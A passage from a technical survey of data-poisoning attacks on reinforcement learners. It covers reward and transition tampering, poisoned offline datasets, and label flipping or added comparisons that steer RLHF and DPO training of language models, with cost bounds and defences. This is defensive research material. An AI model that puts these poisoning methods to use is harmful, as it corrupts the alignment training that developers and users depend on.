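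F(s, a) = γ(1 − δ) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [V(s′) − Vmin], with the sum over s′,

where Vmin is the lowest value of any state. The attack therefore succeeds if F(s, a) is at least as large as the target's shortfall χ(s, a) for every unwanted action. The shortfall must include the enlarged margin that Rakhsha and colleagues use when transitions can change. In the example, staying in A already leads to the state with the lower value, so F(A, stay) is 0, while the shortfall is 0.55 even without a margin.

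The cost of an attack on transitions is the ℓp norm of a list with one entry per state-action pair, the sum of the absolute changes to its next-state probabilities. Moving a probability of 0.1 from one state to another therefore counts as 0.2. If the attacker cannot change rewards, the general theorem of Rakhsha and colleagues gives

(1 − γ + γδα) / (γ · span(V)) · ‖χ₀‖∞ ≤ cost ≤ ‖G‖p.

Here χ₀ is the shortfall without a margin, α is the overlap between next-state distributions, and span(V) is the difference between the highest and lowest state values. G(s, a) is twice the probability that the construction moves for the pair (s, a). The upper bound applies only if the construction can make up every shortfall. The lower bound grows as the state values become more alike, because moving the agent between equally good states achieves nothing. No pair's next-state probabilities can change by more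 than 2 in total, so the attack is impossible if the lower bound exceeds 2. It can also be impossible when the lower bound is well under 2, as in the two-state example, where the bound is about 0.12.

Adding a worse state makes the attack possible. Suppose the example also has a state C with no rewards and no way out. If the attacker makes staying in A lead to C with probability p, the Q-value of staying falls from 5.05 to 5.05 − 4.05p. For a Q-value margin of 0.1, it must fall to 4.4, which requires a p of about 0.16 and a cost of about 0.32.

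Lowering the reward for staying by 0.65 has the same effect. Which change has the lower attack cost depends on how the attacker weights the two. Rakhsha and colleagues assign a weight of Cr per unit of reward and Cp per unit of probability. Their attack changes transitions first wherever γ · Cr · [V(s′) − Vmin] exceeds 2Cp, then uses rewards to make up the remaining shortfall. In this case, changing transitions costs less if Cp is less than about twice Cr. Rangi and colleagues' attacker, who replaces the agent's actions, also changes transitions, but can choose only among the outcomes of actions already available to the agent.

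Finding the cheapest combination, a non-convex problem in general, becomes convex if the attacker leaves the target's own rewards and transitions unchanged. The state values under the target are then constants, as are its travel times between states, and the Q-value of each unwanted action is linear in that action's reward and next-state probabilities. The score margin can be written as a linear condition too:

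[1 − (1 − γ)T₀] · Q-value gap ≥ ε · (1 + γTₐ).

T₀ and Tₐ are the travel times in the earlier formula for a neighbour policy's occupancy. T₀ is one of the constants, and Tₐ is linear in the unwanted action's next-state probabilities.

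## Poisoned data sets and preference labels

Many learners train only on a fixed set of records that somebody else collected, which researchers call batch or offline learning. An attacker who can edit the records makes all his changes before training starts, so his cost depends on how often each action appears in the records, not on how often the agent takes it later.

### Editing recorded rewards

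Ma and colleagues studied this setting in 2019. Each record consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Their first learner builds an MDP from the records, using the average recorded reward for each action in each state as the reward and the share of those records that led to each next state as the transition probability. It then plans in this MDP as if it were the real one. The attacker knows how the learner estimates the MDP and can change only the recorded rewards.

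Every action has to appear at least once in every state, because otherwise the learner has no estimate for it. Ma and colleagues prove that when this condition holds, the attacker can induce any target policy, for instance by writing the same positive reward into every record of a target action and zero into all the others.

This usually changes the rewards far more than necessary. The smallest change that works comes from the convex program described earlier, except that each estimated reward is now the average of several records. Ma and colleagues prove that some optimal attack changes all records of the same action in the same state equally. Shifting an estimate based on N records by d therefore requires a total change of N · |d| under the ℓ1 norm, √N · |d| under ℓ2 and |d| under ℓ∞.

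Suppose the data set for the two-state example comes from an agent that mostly stayed in A, with 1,000 records of staying in A and 10 of each other action. To get a margin of 0.1 in Q-values, the attacker can lower the reward for staying in A by 0.65, at an ℓ1 cost of 650, or raise the reward for staying in B by 0.722, at a cost of about 7.2. Against an agent that learns as it goes, raising the reward had a much higher cost than lowering it, but in a fixed data set it requires changing only ten records.

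The earlier bounds from the optimal Q-values also depend on the number of records. The lower bound is multiplied by Nmin^(1/p), where Nmin is the number of records for the rarest state-action pair, and the total number of records replaces |S||A| in the upper bound. Here they place the ℓ1 cost between 1 and 1,957, a range too wide to be much use when the records are so uneven.

### Linear control

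The second learner that Ma and colleagues study is a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller for machines such as vehicles. The next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus random noise, s′ = As + Ba + w. The reward is minus a quadratic loss, ½sᵀQs + qᵀs + aᵀRa + c, where Q and R are matrices, not Q-values and rewards. The learner estimates these parameters by least squares and then computes the best controller, which always has the linear form a = Ks + k.

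The attacker's target must now be linear and optimal for some loss of this form. In a hypothetical system with one state variable and s′ = s + a, the best K is −γX/(R + γX), where X ≥ 0 and R > 0, so K always lies between −1 and 0. No reward edit can induce a controller that pushes this system further from zero, such as a = 0.5s. Ma and colleagues guarantee a feasible target by having the attacker choose a loss, solve the control problem for it, and use the solution as the target.

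Once the target K is fixed, the equations that make it optimal become linear in the unknown loss, much as fixing the policy made the Q-values linear in the rewards. The remaining difficulty is that the learner's estimation is itself an optimisation, because it allows only matrices Q and R that make the loss sensible. Ma and colleagues move these restrictions into the attacker's problem, which makes it convex but slightly stricter, so the attack they find may change the rewards more than necessary.

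They tested both learners in small simulations. The cost below is the ℓ2 norm of the change.

| Simulation | Target | Cost | Norm of the clean rewards | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two states, "stay" gives 1 and "move" gives 0 | Always move | 2 | 1.41 | 141% |
| Grid with one goal | A different route to the goal | 2.64 | 21.61 | 12% |
| Grid with two goals | The more distant goal | 0.38 | 11.09 | 3% |
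| Vehicle, 400 records | Stop at a different point | 0.73 | 112.94 | 0.6% |

The margin was 1 in the two-state world and 0.1 in the grids. The norm in the first row comes from simple arithmetic. In the grids, the attack raised rewards along the target route and lowered them along the original one, with larger changes near the start.

Ma and colleagues describe the vehicle attack as having a dramatic effect at a tiny cost. The typical change was only about 0.04 per record, but the ratio in the last column is a poor measure of how small an attack is. Adding 10 to every recorded reward would not change the attack or its cost, but it would change the norm of the clean rewards and therefore the ratio. The vehicle's target policy was also mild, since it kept the controller's response to position and speed almost unchanged and moved only the stopping point.

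### Several agents and uncertain estimates

Unlike the tabular learner, which trusts its estimates however few records they rest on, more careful learners allow for errors. *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who faces n such learners. All of them receive the same records of past play, in which each can see everyone's actions and its own rewards. The attacker can change every agent's rewards within a range from −b to b, at a cost equal to the ℓ1 norm of the changes.

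The attacker wants each agent's target action to be dominant, by a margin ι, in every state and at every step. He then only has to assume that the agents avoid dominated actions. Since he doesn't know how cautious they are, he requires dominance in every plausible game, meaning every game whose rewards and transitions lie within confidence intervals around the estimates from the records. The lowest plausible Q-value of the target action must exceed the highest plausible Q-value of every alternative by ι. Wu and colleagues show that the attacker's problem is still a linear program.

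The attacker cannot treat the agents one at a time. Suppose that in the original game, two agents each get 3 if both choose action 1 and 0 if both choose action 2. If they choose differently, the one with action 1 gets 1 and the other gets 2. Action 1 is already dominant, so an attacker who wants both agents to choose it doesn't need to change any rewards. But an attacker who considers each agent alone would compare only the average recorded rewards of its actions. If the partner chose action 2 in 90% of the records of action 1, and action 1 in 90% of the records of action 2, action 1 averages 1.2 and action 2 averages 1.8, so the attacker would change rewards unnecessarily.

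The records have to include every combination of actions in every state at every step. If one is missing, Wu and colleagues prove that some learners resist every attack of this kind. With full coverage, a sufficient condition is

ι ≤ 2b − (H + 1)ρ,

where H is the number of steps and ρ is the largest half-width of the confidence intervals for the rewards. Take two agents with two actions each, ten states, ten steps, rewards between −1 and 1, a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence. With a standard confidence interval, the condition holds if each combination appears about 1,200 times in every state at every step. More records make the learners surer of what they see, and so easier to mislead.

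In the worst case, the rewards in the records are the opposite of what the attacker needs. His cost is then at least

N · H · |S| · n · A^(n−1) · (2b + 2ρ + ι),

where N is the number of records per combination in each state and step, and A is the number of actions per agent. With two actions, going from two agents to ten multiplies n · A^(n−1) by 1,280. Wu and colleagues call this exponential growth the price of assuming so little about the learners. Much of it comes from the size of the data set, however. Full coverage requires n · A^n recorded rewards for each state, step and repetition, so the bound per recorded reward is (2b + 2ρ + ι)/A, whatever the number of agents.

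### Learning from comparisons

Developers of language models often train them on records that contain no rewards at all. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, a reward model r learns from these labels. It usually assumes that a person prefers answer y to answer z with probability σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)), where x is the prompt and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The language model then learns to give answers with a high reward without moving too far from a reference policy, usually the model before this stage. Its ideal policy is

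π(y | x) ∝ πref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ),

which is the probabilistic agent from earlier with a reference policy added. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the policy on the labels without a separate reward model.

In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025), the attacker is an annotator who can change which answer wins a comparison but cannot change the prompts or answers. The attacker's cost is the number of labels flipped.

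The attacker can flip fewer labels because many sets of labels lead to the same reward model. As with shaping, many reward functions also lead to the same policy, because adding a constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt doesn't change the answers' probabilities. This doesn't reduce the number of flips, because each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt, so the constant cancels.

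Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of n fixed features of an answer. The labels then affect the fitted weights only through one total per feature, which is the winner's value minus the loser's, summed over all comparisons. Any two sets of labels with the same totals therefore produce the same reward model, even if they disagree on individual comparisons. When there are far more comparisons than features, the attacker has many such sets to choose from.

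In a made-up example, the model has one feature, answer length. In three comparisons, the longer answer is longer by 1, 1 and 2 units, and the annotators prefer it each time. An attacker could make the model give length no weight by flipping either the first two labels or only the third, because in both cases the preferences for longer and shorter answers balance at 2 units each.

Kusaka and colleagues let the attacker choose a probability for each label instead of a whole label. Write θO for the original probabilities and θA for those of an attack that works, and let each column of Φ hold the feature differences of one comparison. The cheapest attack with the same effect then solves

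minimise ‖ζ‖ over ζ, subject to: Φζ = Φ(θA − θO) and every entry of θO + ζ lies between 0 and 1.

This is a convex program, and a linear one under ℓ1. The comparisons must cover every direction in which answers can differ, so that the labels determine the reward model up to the constants.

Let d be the part of θA − θO that affects the feature totals, which is its projection onto the rows of Φ. Under ℓ1, the minimum cost is at least

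‖d‖₂² / ‖d‖∞.

The minimum cost is at most ‖d‖₁ if adding d to the original probabilities keeps them between 0 and 1. In the example with three comparisons, d is (−1/3, −1/3, −2/3), so the lower and upper bounds are 1 and 1.33, and the true minimum is 1. If adding d pushes a probability outside that range, the upper bound uses a mixture of d and the original attack. In that case, if the original attack uses whole labels, the mixture contains only the original attack, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a lower cost.

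Adding features never lowers the minimum cost, as long as the larger set can express everything the smaller one could. When training also changes the features, the labels no longer determine a unique reward model. For this case, Kusaka and colleagues prove a lower bound that assumes the worst for the model's owner, with the attacker having to match only a single total. They consider this too pessimistic to describe real training.

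### Tests on language models

In a test on language models, Kusaka and colleagues used an existing attack that flipped 5% of the labels to make the models write longer answers, then looked for a smaller set of flips with the same effect. They trained the models with DPO on two public data sets, of 73,907 and 160,800 comparisons. The number of comparisons per feature in the table is a calculated figure.

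| Data set and model | Comparisons per feature | Reduction in flips | Increase in length, original attack | Increase in length, cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 18 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 14 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 39 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
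| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 31 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |

In every row, the saving grew with the number of comparisons per feature, as the theory suggests. The method saved nothing on a third data set, which had fewer training comparisons than the models had features.

The evidence is weaker for the claim that the attack that flips fewer labels has the same effect. On HH-RLHF it had a smaller effect on all three models, and for Phi-3.5-mini the effect halved while the number of flips fell by less than a third. Some of the differences may be noise, since the standard errors for the original attack on the Llama models were 36 and 55 percentage points. But the theory also assumes fixed features and probabilities, whereas DPO changed the whole model and the attack had to round to whole labels. All three models are now several generations old.

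### When labels can only flip completely

With one annotator per comparison, an attacker can only flip a label or leave it unchanged. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyses this case for DPO with log-linear policies, whose probabilities are proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of features. Flipping comparison i shifts the gradient of the training objective by a fixed vector vᵢ, regardless of the policy's current weights. This vector is the feature difference between the two answers multiplied by β, a constant in the DPO objective.

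Training ends where the gradient is zero, so to make it end at the target's weights, the attacker must flip labels whose effects on the gradient add up to −g, where g is the gradient of the clean objective at those weights. Deciding whether any set of flips gets within a given distance of −g is NP-hard. Kusaka and colleagues avoid this difficulty by letting each label be flipped with some probability, but rounding those probabilities to actual flips introduces an error.

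Some conclusions do not require solving the hard problem. If the attacker may miss −g by at most e, he needs at least (‖g‖ − e)/(2β) flips, because no feature vector is longer than 1 and no flip can therefore shift the gradient by more than 2β. A sharper result takes directions into account. No K flips are enough if

(‖g‖ − e)² > B² · [K + μ · K(K − 1)],

where B is the length of the longest vᵢ and μ is the largest absolute cosine between any two of them. Suppose that ‖g‖ − e is 10 and B is 1. If some flips push in exactly the same direction, so that μ is 1, the condition rules out fewer than 10 flips. If μ is 0.1, it rules out fewer than 28. An owner can use the condition to certify that a particular target is out of reach, but failing it doesn't mean that an attack exists.

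Yang and colleagues also tested attacks on small subsets of Stanford Human Preferences, a data set of Reddit preferences. On 50 comparisons, flipping seven labels produced a policy at a distance of 0.012 from the target and 0.224 from the policy trained on clean labels. They had built the target from seven known flips, so a successful attack was certain to exist. The test doesn't show how often an attacker could reach a target chosen for other reasons.

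### Adding comparisons

An attacker may be able to add new preference comparisons to a data set but not edit existing ones. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, study how many comparisons the attacker must add to make the agent adopt a chosen policy. They assume that the attacker knows the environment and can find two answers with any desired feature difference.

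For RLHF without a reference policy, the target is deterministic, and they use the neighbour conditions of Rakhsha and colleagues to describe the rewards that induce it. If the data set is otherwise empty, the number of comparisons needed is at most

(ε² · λ · |S||A|) / (ξ · σmin²), rounded up.

Here ε is the margin and λ is the strength of the penalty on large reward weights. The constant ξ, about 0.28, limits how much one comparison can affect the weights. σmin measures how distinctly the features separate the target from its neighbours, and the bound becomes very large when that separation is slight. With n̄ clean comparisons already in the data set, Nika and colleagues obtain an upper bound proportional to 2n̄ + λ.

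For DPO they also have a lower bound. If θ† and θref are the weights of the target and reference policies, and the attacker may miss θ† by a distance of r, he needs at least

2 · ⌈λ(‖θ† − θref‖ − r)² / (2ξ)⌉ − n̄

comparisons. The brackets mean rounding up. When there are no clean data, they also give a matching upper bound. With λ = 1, a distance of 10 and a negligible r, the number is 360.

The lower bound falls as the number of clean comparisons grows, because those comparisons might already favour the target. Only the upper bounds increase. Yang and colleagues cite the work as showing that an attacker must add comparisons in proportion to the size of the original data set, but these bounds don't prove that.

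Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes harder to attack relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the reference policy. They divide DPO's lower bound by RLHF's upper bound, so the comparison is uninformative when the lower bound is zero or negative. For a data set the size of HH-RLHF, with λ = 1, the distance between the target and reference weights would have to exceed about 210 for the comparison to be informative. They argue that large distances are common in practice, but their only support is the remark that targets often differ a great deal from the reference.

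### Comparing the costs

Changes to rewards, flipped labels and added comparisons are measured in different units, and only the last two have a natural conversion rate. In DPO with log-linear policies, flipping a label removes one comparison and adds its opposite. Adding the opposite without removing the original has only a fraction of this effect. At the target's weights, that fraction is the probability that the target policy's implied reward gives to the original label. If this probability is 0.1, adding ten copies of the opposite comparison has the same effect as one flip. An attacker who can invent answers may do better than by copying existing pairs, so the rate applies only to comparisons with the same feature difference.

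There is no rate for converting between changes to labels and changes to rewards, because the scale of rewards is arbitrary and a count of labels is not. The 0.6% for the simulated vehicle is a ratio of two norms, and the 5% in the language-model tests is a share of labels, so comparing them does not show which system is easier to attack.

Totals also depend on the size of the data set. Repeating every record once doubles the ℓ1 cost of a reward attack and the minimum cost in Kusaka and colleagues' program, even though the learner would learn the same thing. Shares are therefore more informative than totals for attacks that edit records. None of these units measures how hard it is to get access to the data.

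### Learners that expect flipped labels

A learner can correct for flipped preference labels if it can model the pattern of flips. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) gives a training loss whose minimum on flipped labels coincides with its minimum on clean ones, given enough data. An attacker who picks the most damaging labels to flip need not follow such a pattern.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, defend against any choice of up to K flips. The size of a flip's effect on the gradient depends only on the two answers, so the learner can compute it without knowing which labels are false. Their method drops the K comparisons with the largest possible effects, and a softer version gives them less weight. Let S be the sum of those K effects, δ the largest effect that remains, and N the number of comparisons. The gradient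 then differs from the one on complete clean data by at most

(Kδ + S)/N + Kδ/(N − K).

This formula doesn't prove that dropping comparisons helps. Without a defence, K flips shift the gradient by at most S/N, a smaller bound than the formula gives. The first term is a generous allowance for the clean information the learner throws away. The actual loss may be much smaller, but the learner can't calculate it without the clean labels. Yang and colleagues say their guarantee does not rank the methods.

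The experiments are more encouraging for one kind of attack. They used 160,000 training comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences with 30% of the labels flipped, which the paper describes as a severe stress test and not an estimate of real attacks. When the flips hit the comparisons with the largest effects, which is the attack the defence is built for, dropping those comparisons cut the KL divergence between the learned and clean policies from 0.155 to 0.018. Against a targeted attack, the best variant reached 0.118, compared with 0.130 for a learner that only penalised large departures from the reference weights.

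With fewer flips, the information lost could outweigh the protection. The learner also has to guess K. If the guess is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the learner needlessly discards good comparisons.

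## Planning well under rewards that may have been poisoned

Some environments resist attack by their structure, but in the others an agent has to defend itself. If it knows that the attacker chose the cheapest sufficient change, the poisoned rewards tell it something about the original ones. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, base a defence on this. Their agent knows the transitions and sees the poisoned rewards R̂, but not the original rewards. It can work out the target π†, which is the only optimal policy under R̂. The attacker minimised the ℓ2 norm for a score margin of ε, and at first the agent knows ε. It then solves a max-min problem:

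maximise over π the smallest ρ(π, R) among all rewards R that the attacker's program would have turned into R̂.

The attacker may change the rewards by any amount.

### The original rewards that remain possible

The rewards under which the target scores at least ε more than every neighbour policy form a region with one flat wall per neighbour. An attacker who minimises the ℓ2 norm of the change moves the original rewards to the nearest point of this region, R̂, and the shortest path to a wall meets it at a right angle. The agent can therefore move back from R̂ towards the original rewards at right angles to the walls that R̂ touches. These walls belong to the target's closest rivals, the neighbours that score exactly ε less than it.

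Let ψ(π) list the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each action in each state. The possible original rewards are then

R = R̂ + Σ α(s, a) · [ψ(π†{s;a}) − ψ(π†)], with every α(s, a) ≥ 0 and the sum over the closest rivals.

If there are no closest rivals, the attacker changed nothing.

In the two-state example, the cheapest ℓ2 attack with a margin of 0.1 leaves rewards of 0.643 for staying in A, 0.036 for going, 0.821 for staying in B and 0 for going back. The only closest rival is the policy of staying in A. It spends all its time on that action, while the target spends a tenth of its time going and nine tenths staying in B. The possible original rewards are therefore

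- A, stay: 0.643 + α
- A, go: 0.036 − 0.1α
- B, stay: 0.821 − 0.9α
- B, back: 0

for any α of at least 0. The true value is 0.357, which gives back 1, 0, 0.5 and 0, but the agent cannot know this.

### The safest policy

For any possible original reward, the score of a policy π is

ρ(π, R) = ρ(π, R̂) + Σ α(s, a) · Γ(π), where Γ(π) is the dot product of ψ(π) and ψ(π†{s;a}) − ψ(π†).

Γ(π) is positive if π spends its time more like the rival than like the target. Since α has no upper limit, a policy with a negative Γ for any closest rival could have an arbitrarily low true score. If no Γ is negative, the worst case is α = 0, where the true rewards equal R̂. The agent therefore maximises its score under R̂ among the policies with no negative Γ. This is a linear program in the shares of time, and it always has a solution because a policy that never takes a target action satisfies every condition.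 The resulting policy's true score is at least its score under R̂.

In the example, the share of time spent staying in A must be at least 0.1 times the share spent going plus 0.9 times the share spent staying in B. The best policy that meets this condition stays in A with probability 0.89 on each visit, goes with probability 0.11, and never leaves B. Choosing randomly at the start between following the target (55%) and staying in A forever (45%) gives the same score.

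| Policy | Score if α = 0 (no attack) | Score if α = 0.357 (the truth) | Score if α = 1 | Lowest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.743 | 0.45 | −0.077 | No limit |
| Stay in A | 0.643 | 1 | 1.643 | 0.643 |
| Defence | 0.698 | 0.698 | 0.698 | 0.698 |

The defence scores the same under every possible original reward because its Γ is exactly zero. If the rewards were genuine, it would cost the agent 0.045. (As before, it is enough for the argument that the target visits both states.)

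A single-state example in the published version of the paper, by Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2023), makes the reason for randomising clearer. The attacker wants the agent to choose an action with a reward of 3, and the best two of the other six actions have rewards of 10 and 9. To make the chosen action better than the others by a margin of 1, the attacker raises its reward to 8 and lowers the other two to 7. The three rewards add up to 22 before and after the attack, so an agent that picks each of these actions a third of the time earns 22/3, or about 7.3, whichever set of rewards is real.

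### How much harm the defence prevents

The score guarantee does not show how far the agent falls short of the best policy. The 2021 paper measures the harm as the score of the best policy minus the score of the agent's policy, both under the original rewards. For the defence policy πD,

harm(πD) ≤ max{Δ̂, ζ/(1 + ζ) · [harm(π†) + ε] + Δ̂ − ε}.

Δ̂ is the score under R̂ that the agent gives up by not following the target. ζ is the largest value of [Γ(π) − Γ(πD)]/[Γ(πD) − Γ(π†)] over closest rivals and deterministic policies π. In the example, Γ is 1 for staying in A, 0 for the defence and −0.82 for the target, so ζ is 1.22 and the factor ζ/(1 + ζ) is 0.55. The bound is then 0.302, which equals the harm that remains with the defence, compared with 0.55 without it.

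If actions do not affect the next state, the factor is ½, and Banihashem and colleagues construct a case in which no defence can do noticeably better. The bound also requires the defence's Γ to be at least as high as the target's for every closest rival. When this condition fails, the defence can do arbitrarily more harm than obeying the attacker, depending on the original rewards. The published version omits these bounds from its main text and leaves a general treatment to future work.

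In simulations on the four-state chain with a margin of ε = 0.1, the true score was 0.34 for the best policy, −0.42 for the target and 0.03 for the defence policy, so the defence recovered about 60% of the loss caused by the attack. If the poisoned rewards had been genuine, the defence policy would have scored 0.03 and the target 0.11. Adding random noise to the rewards after the attack weakened the defence, because the agent could no longer tell which neighbouring policies scored exactly ε below the target. A wider tolerance helped when rewards were noisy but could lower the score when they were not.

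### Misjudging the attacker

An agent that does not know the attacker's margin can choose an upper limit εD for it. Let ε̂ be the smallest gap between the target and any neighbour under R̂. If the attacker changed the rewards, ε̂ equals the margin, so the agent can compute the margin from R̂ and needs εD only to decide whether to suspect an attack.

| | Limit εD at least ε̂ | Limit εD below ε̂ |
|---|---|---|
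| Rewards poisoned | Same defence as with a known margin | Agent follows the target, with no protection |
| Rewards genuine | Agent generally gives up some score | Agent follows the best policy, at no cost |

An attacker who knows the limit can exploit it by using a margin just above it. If the agent in the example sets εD to 0.2, this raises the attacker's ℓ2 cost from 0.482 to 0.556, and the agent treats the poisoned rewards as genuine and scores 0.45. A higher limit raises this cost further, but the agent then distrusts more genuine rewards. In the single-state case, an agent with a limit of 2 that received the original rewards would choose at random between the actions worth 10 and 9, and lose 0.5 on average.

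The agent also has to know how the attacker measures cost. The published version shows how much depends on this:

- **Any cost function:** if the agent cannot rule out an attacker who doesn't care how much he changes, no policy has a guarantee.
- **Some ℓp norm with finite p:** a policy that never takes the target's actions truly scores at least what it appears to score, because such an attacker never raises the rewards of other actions. Finding the safest policy is NP-hard.
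- **The ℓ∞ norm:** for some poisoned rewards no policy has a guarantee, even if the agent knows the norm. Such an attacker can alter some rewards at no extra cost, such as the one for going back from B in the example.
- **The ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm:** if the agent knows which one it is, the problem is convex.

Knowing the attacker's norm does not always help. In the example, an ℓ1 attacker only cuts the reward for staying in A, to 0.35. An agent that knows this concludes that the original reward for staying was 0.35 or more and that the other rewards are genuine. In the worst case nobody attacked, so the safest policy is the target, and the agent scores 0.45. An agent that wrongly assumes an ℓ2 attacker randomises as before and scores 0.698. The max-min criterion maximises the lowest possible score, and under the ℓ1 attack the target's score is certain. The criterion ignores the reward the agent misses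 in A. Banihashem and colleagues suggest studying defences that instead compare the agent with the target or with the best policy.

An agent that faces the same kind of attack repeatedly can learn which limit works. In *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023), the attacker adjusts his margin over T rounds while the agent chooses from a fixed list of limits and learns its true score after each round. The agent's total shortfall against the best single limit grows in proportion to √T, up to logarithmic factors, and no method can improve on √T if the rewards in each round can be arbitrary. Learning causes this shortfall even if nobody attacks, whereas an undefended agent would then lose nothing. In the nine-state navigation task, the agent had to compare only 20 limits, while a learner that ignored the poisoned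 rewards and relied on past scores had to compare 512 policies and improved much later. But the method requires a true score that the attacker cannot alter, and many victims cannot observe one.

### Learners that assume limited corruption

Other defences assume a limit on how much the attacker can change, but nothing about his aim. The total corruption C is the sum of his changes over T rounds, and the goal is low regret against the best policy for the original environment. In *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019), C counts the corrupted episodes and the regret grows roughly as C√T. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lowers this to √T + C for small environments, and the learner doesn't need to know C. According to *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026), a matching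 lower bound exists for this kind of guarantee. When C is zero, the regret is of order √T, as for an ordinary learner.

This guarantee does not rule out the attacks on learning agents described earlier, in which the total change grows only with the learner's regret. That total covers only rewards that the learner collected, whereas C must also include changes to rewards that it did not collect. Otherwise, an attacker could steer this learner to a bad target with a C of order √T, and its regret would grow in proportion to T, which contradicts the bound. For example, a standing cut of 0.65 to the reward for staying in A counts in every round, for a total of 6,500 over 10,000 rounds, although the attacker might alter only 100 rewards that the learner sees. The guarantee allows a regret of that size, so it does not protect the learner from this attack.

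A bound from June 2026 depends on how clearly the best action stands out. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) gives a regret of at most order

U + √(UC) + H^(3/2) |S|^(7/2) |A|^(3/2) log²T, with U = H²|S|⁴|A| log²T/Δmin,

where H is the length of an episode and Δmin is the smallest gap between the best action and another. Without corruption, the middle term disappears and the learner pays nothing extra. But the bound says little until T is large. With two states, two actions, ten steps per episode and a gap of 0.1, U is about 2.7 million after 10,000 episodes, when the learner could have lost at most 100,000. For large C the bound is also lower than the lower bound allows against the original environment, so it can only measure regret under the rewards as the learner received them. A victim of policy teaching would have to add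 a term proportional to C.

Not knowing C can itself increase regret. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026) studies a seller who sets prices for a sequence of different buyers. It proves that a seller who does not know C cannot guarantee regret of order C + log T with probability 1 − 1/T. A seller with very low regret on clean data rarely tries certain prices, so an adversary can corrupt a stretch of rounds in which those prices hardly appear. The result covers pricing, not MDPs.

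A learner with a fixed data set may have to be told a limit on the corruption. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) assumes a known total corruption ζ over n episodes. In a linear MDP with d features, the corruption adds an error of order ζd/n, which matches the lower bound. With 10 features, 100,000 episodes and a ζ of 100, this is about 0.01, ignoring constants. If the learner prepares for this much corruption, its guarantee includes the added error even when the data are clean.

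### Training with a certificate

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, assume a limit on the number of poisoned records and calculate how much return is safe. They use differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no small group of records has much influence. If up to r records change, the probability of any training outcome changes by at most a factor of e^η, plus a small constant δ. If b is the highest possible return, it follows that

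expected return after poisoning ≥ e^(−η) · (expected return on clean data − bδ).

If δ is negligible, the agent keeps at least half of its return as long as η is at most 0.69.

They can also certify individual actions by training 50 policies with different noise and taking a vote among them. Poisoning can change any action's probability by at most a factor of e^η, so the winning action stays ahead if its probability is more than e^(2η) times the runner-up's. An action with 90% of the votes against 10% is safe up to an η of about 1.1, ignoring δ and sampling error.

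In the video game Freeway, Liu and colleagues certified a loss of less than half with 7.17% of the recorded games poisoned (70 of 976). They report 0.008% for COPA, an earlier certified method. But 0.008% of 976 games is less than a tenth of one game, so this may be a fraction printed as a percentage. If so, COPA tolerated 0.8%, and the improvement is about ninefold, not 900-fold. The two figures also measure slightly different things, because COPA certifies specific runs of the game, cut to a fifth of their normal length.

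The noise lowers the return even if every record is clean:

| Task | No noise | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 20.1 | 16.9 | 16.6 | 16.0 |
| Breakout | 385.4 | 366.6 | 320.8 | 268.4 |
| Half Cheetah | 96.5 | 90.5 | 87.0 | 83.4 |

At the highest noise level, returns fall by between 14% and 30%. The loss depends heavily on the learning algorithm, and a second algorithm's return in Breakout fell from 389.3 to 102.7. The certificate's loss is relative to these reduced returns, so the two losses compound.

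An attacker who edits single steps instead of whole games can change about ten times as many items before the certificate fails. In Freeway that is roughly 700 of 2 million steps, or 0.035%. In the earlier two-state data set, changing the ten records of staying in B, about 1% of all records, was enough to make the agent adopt the target policy.
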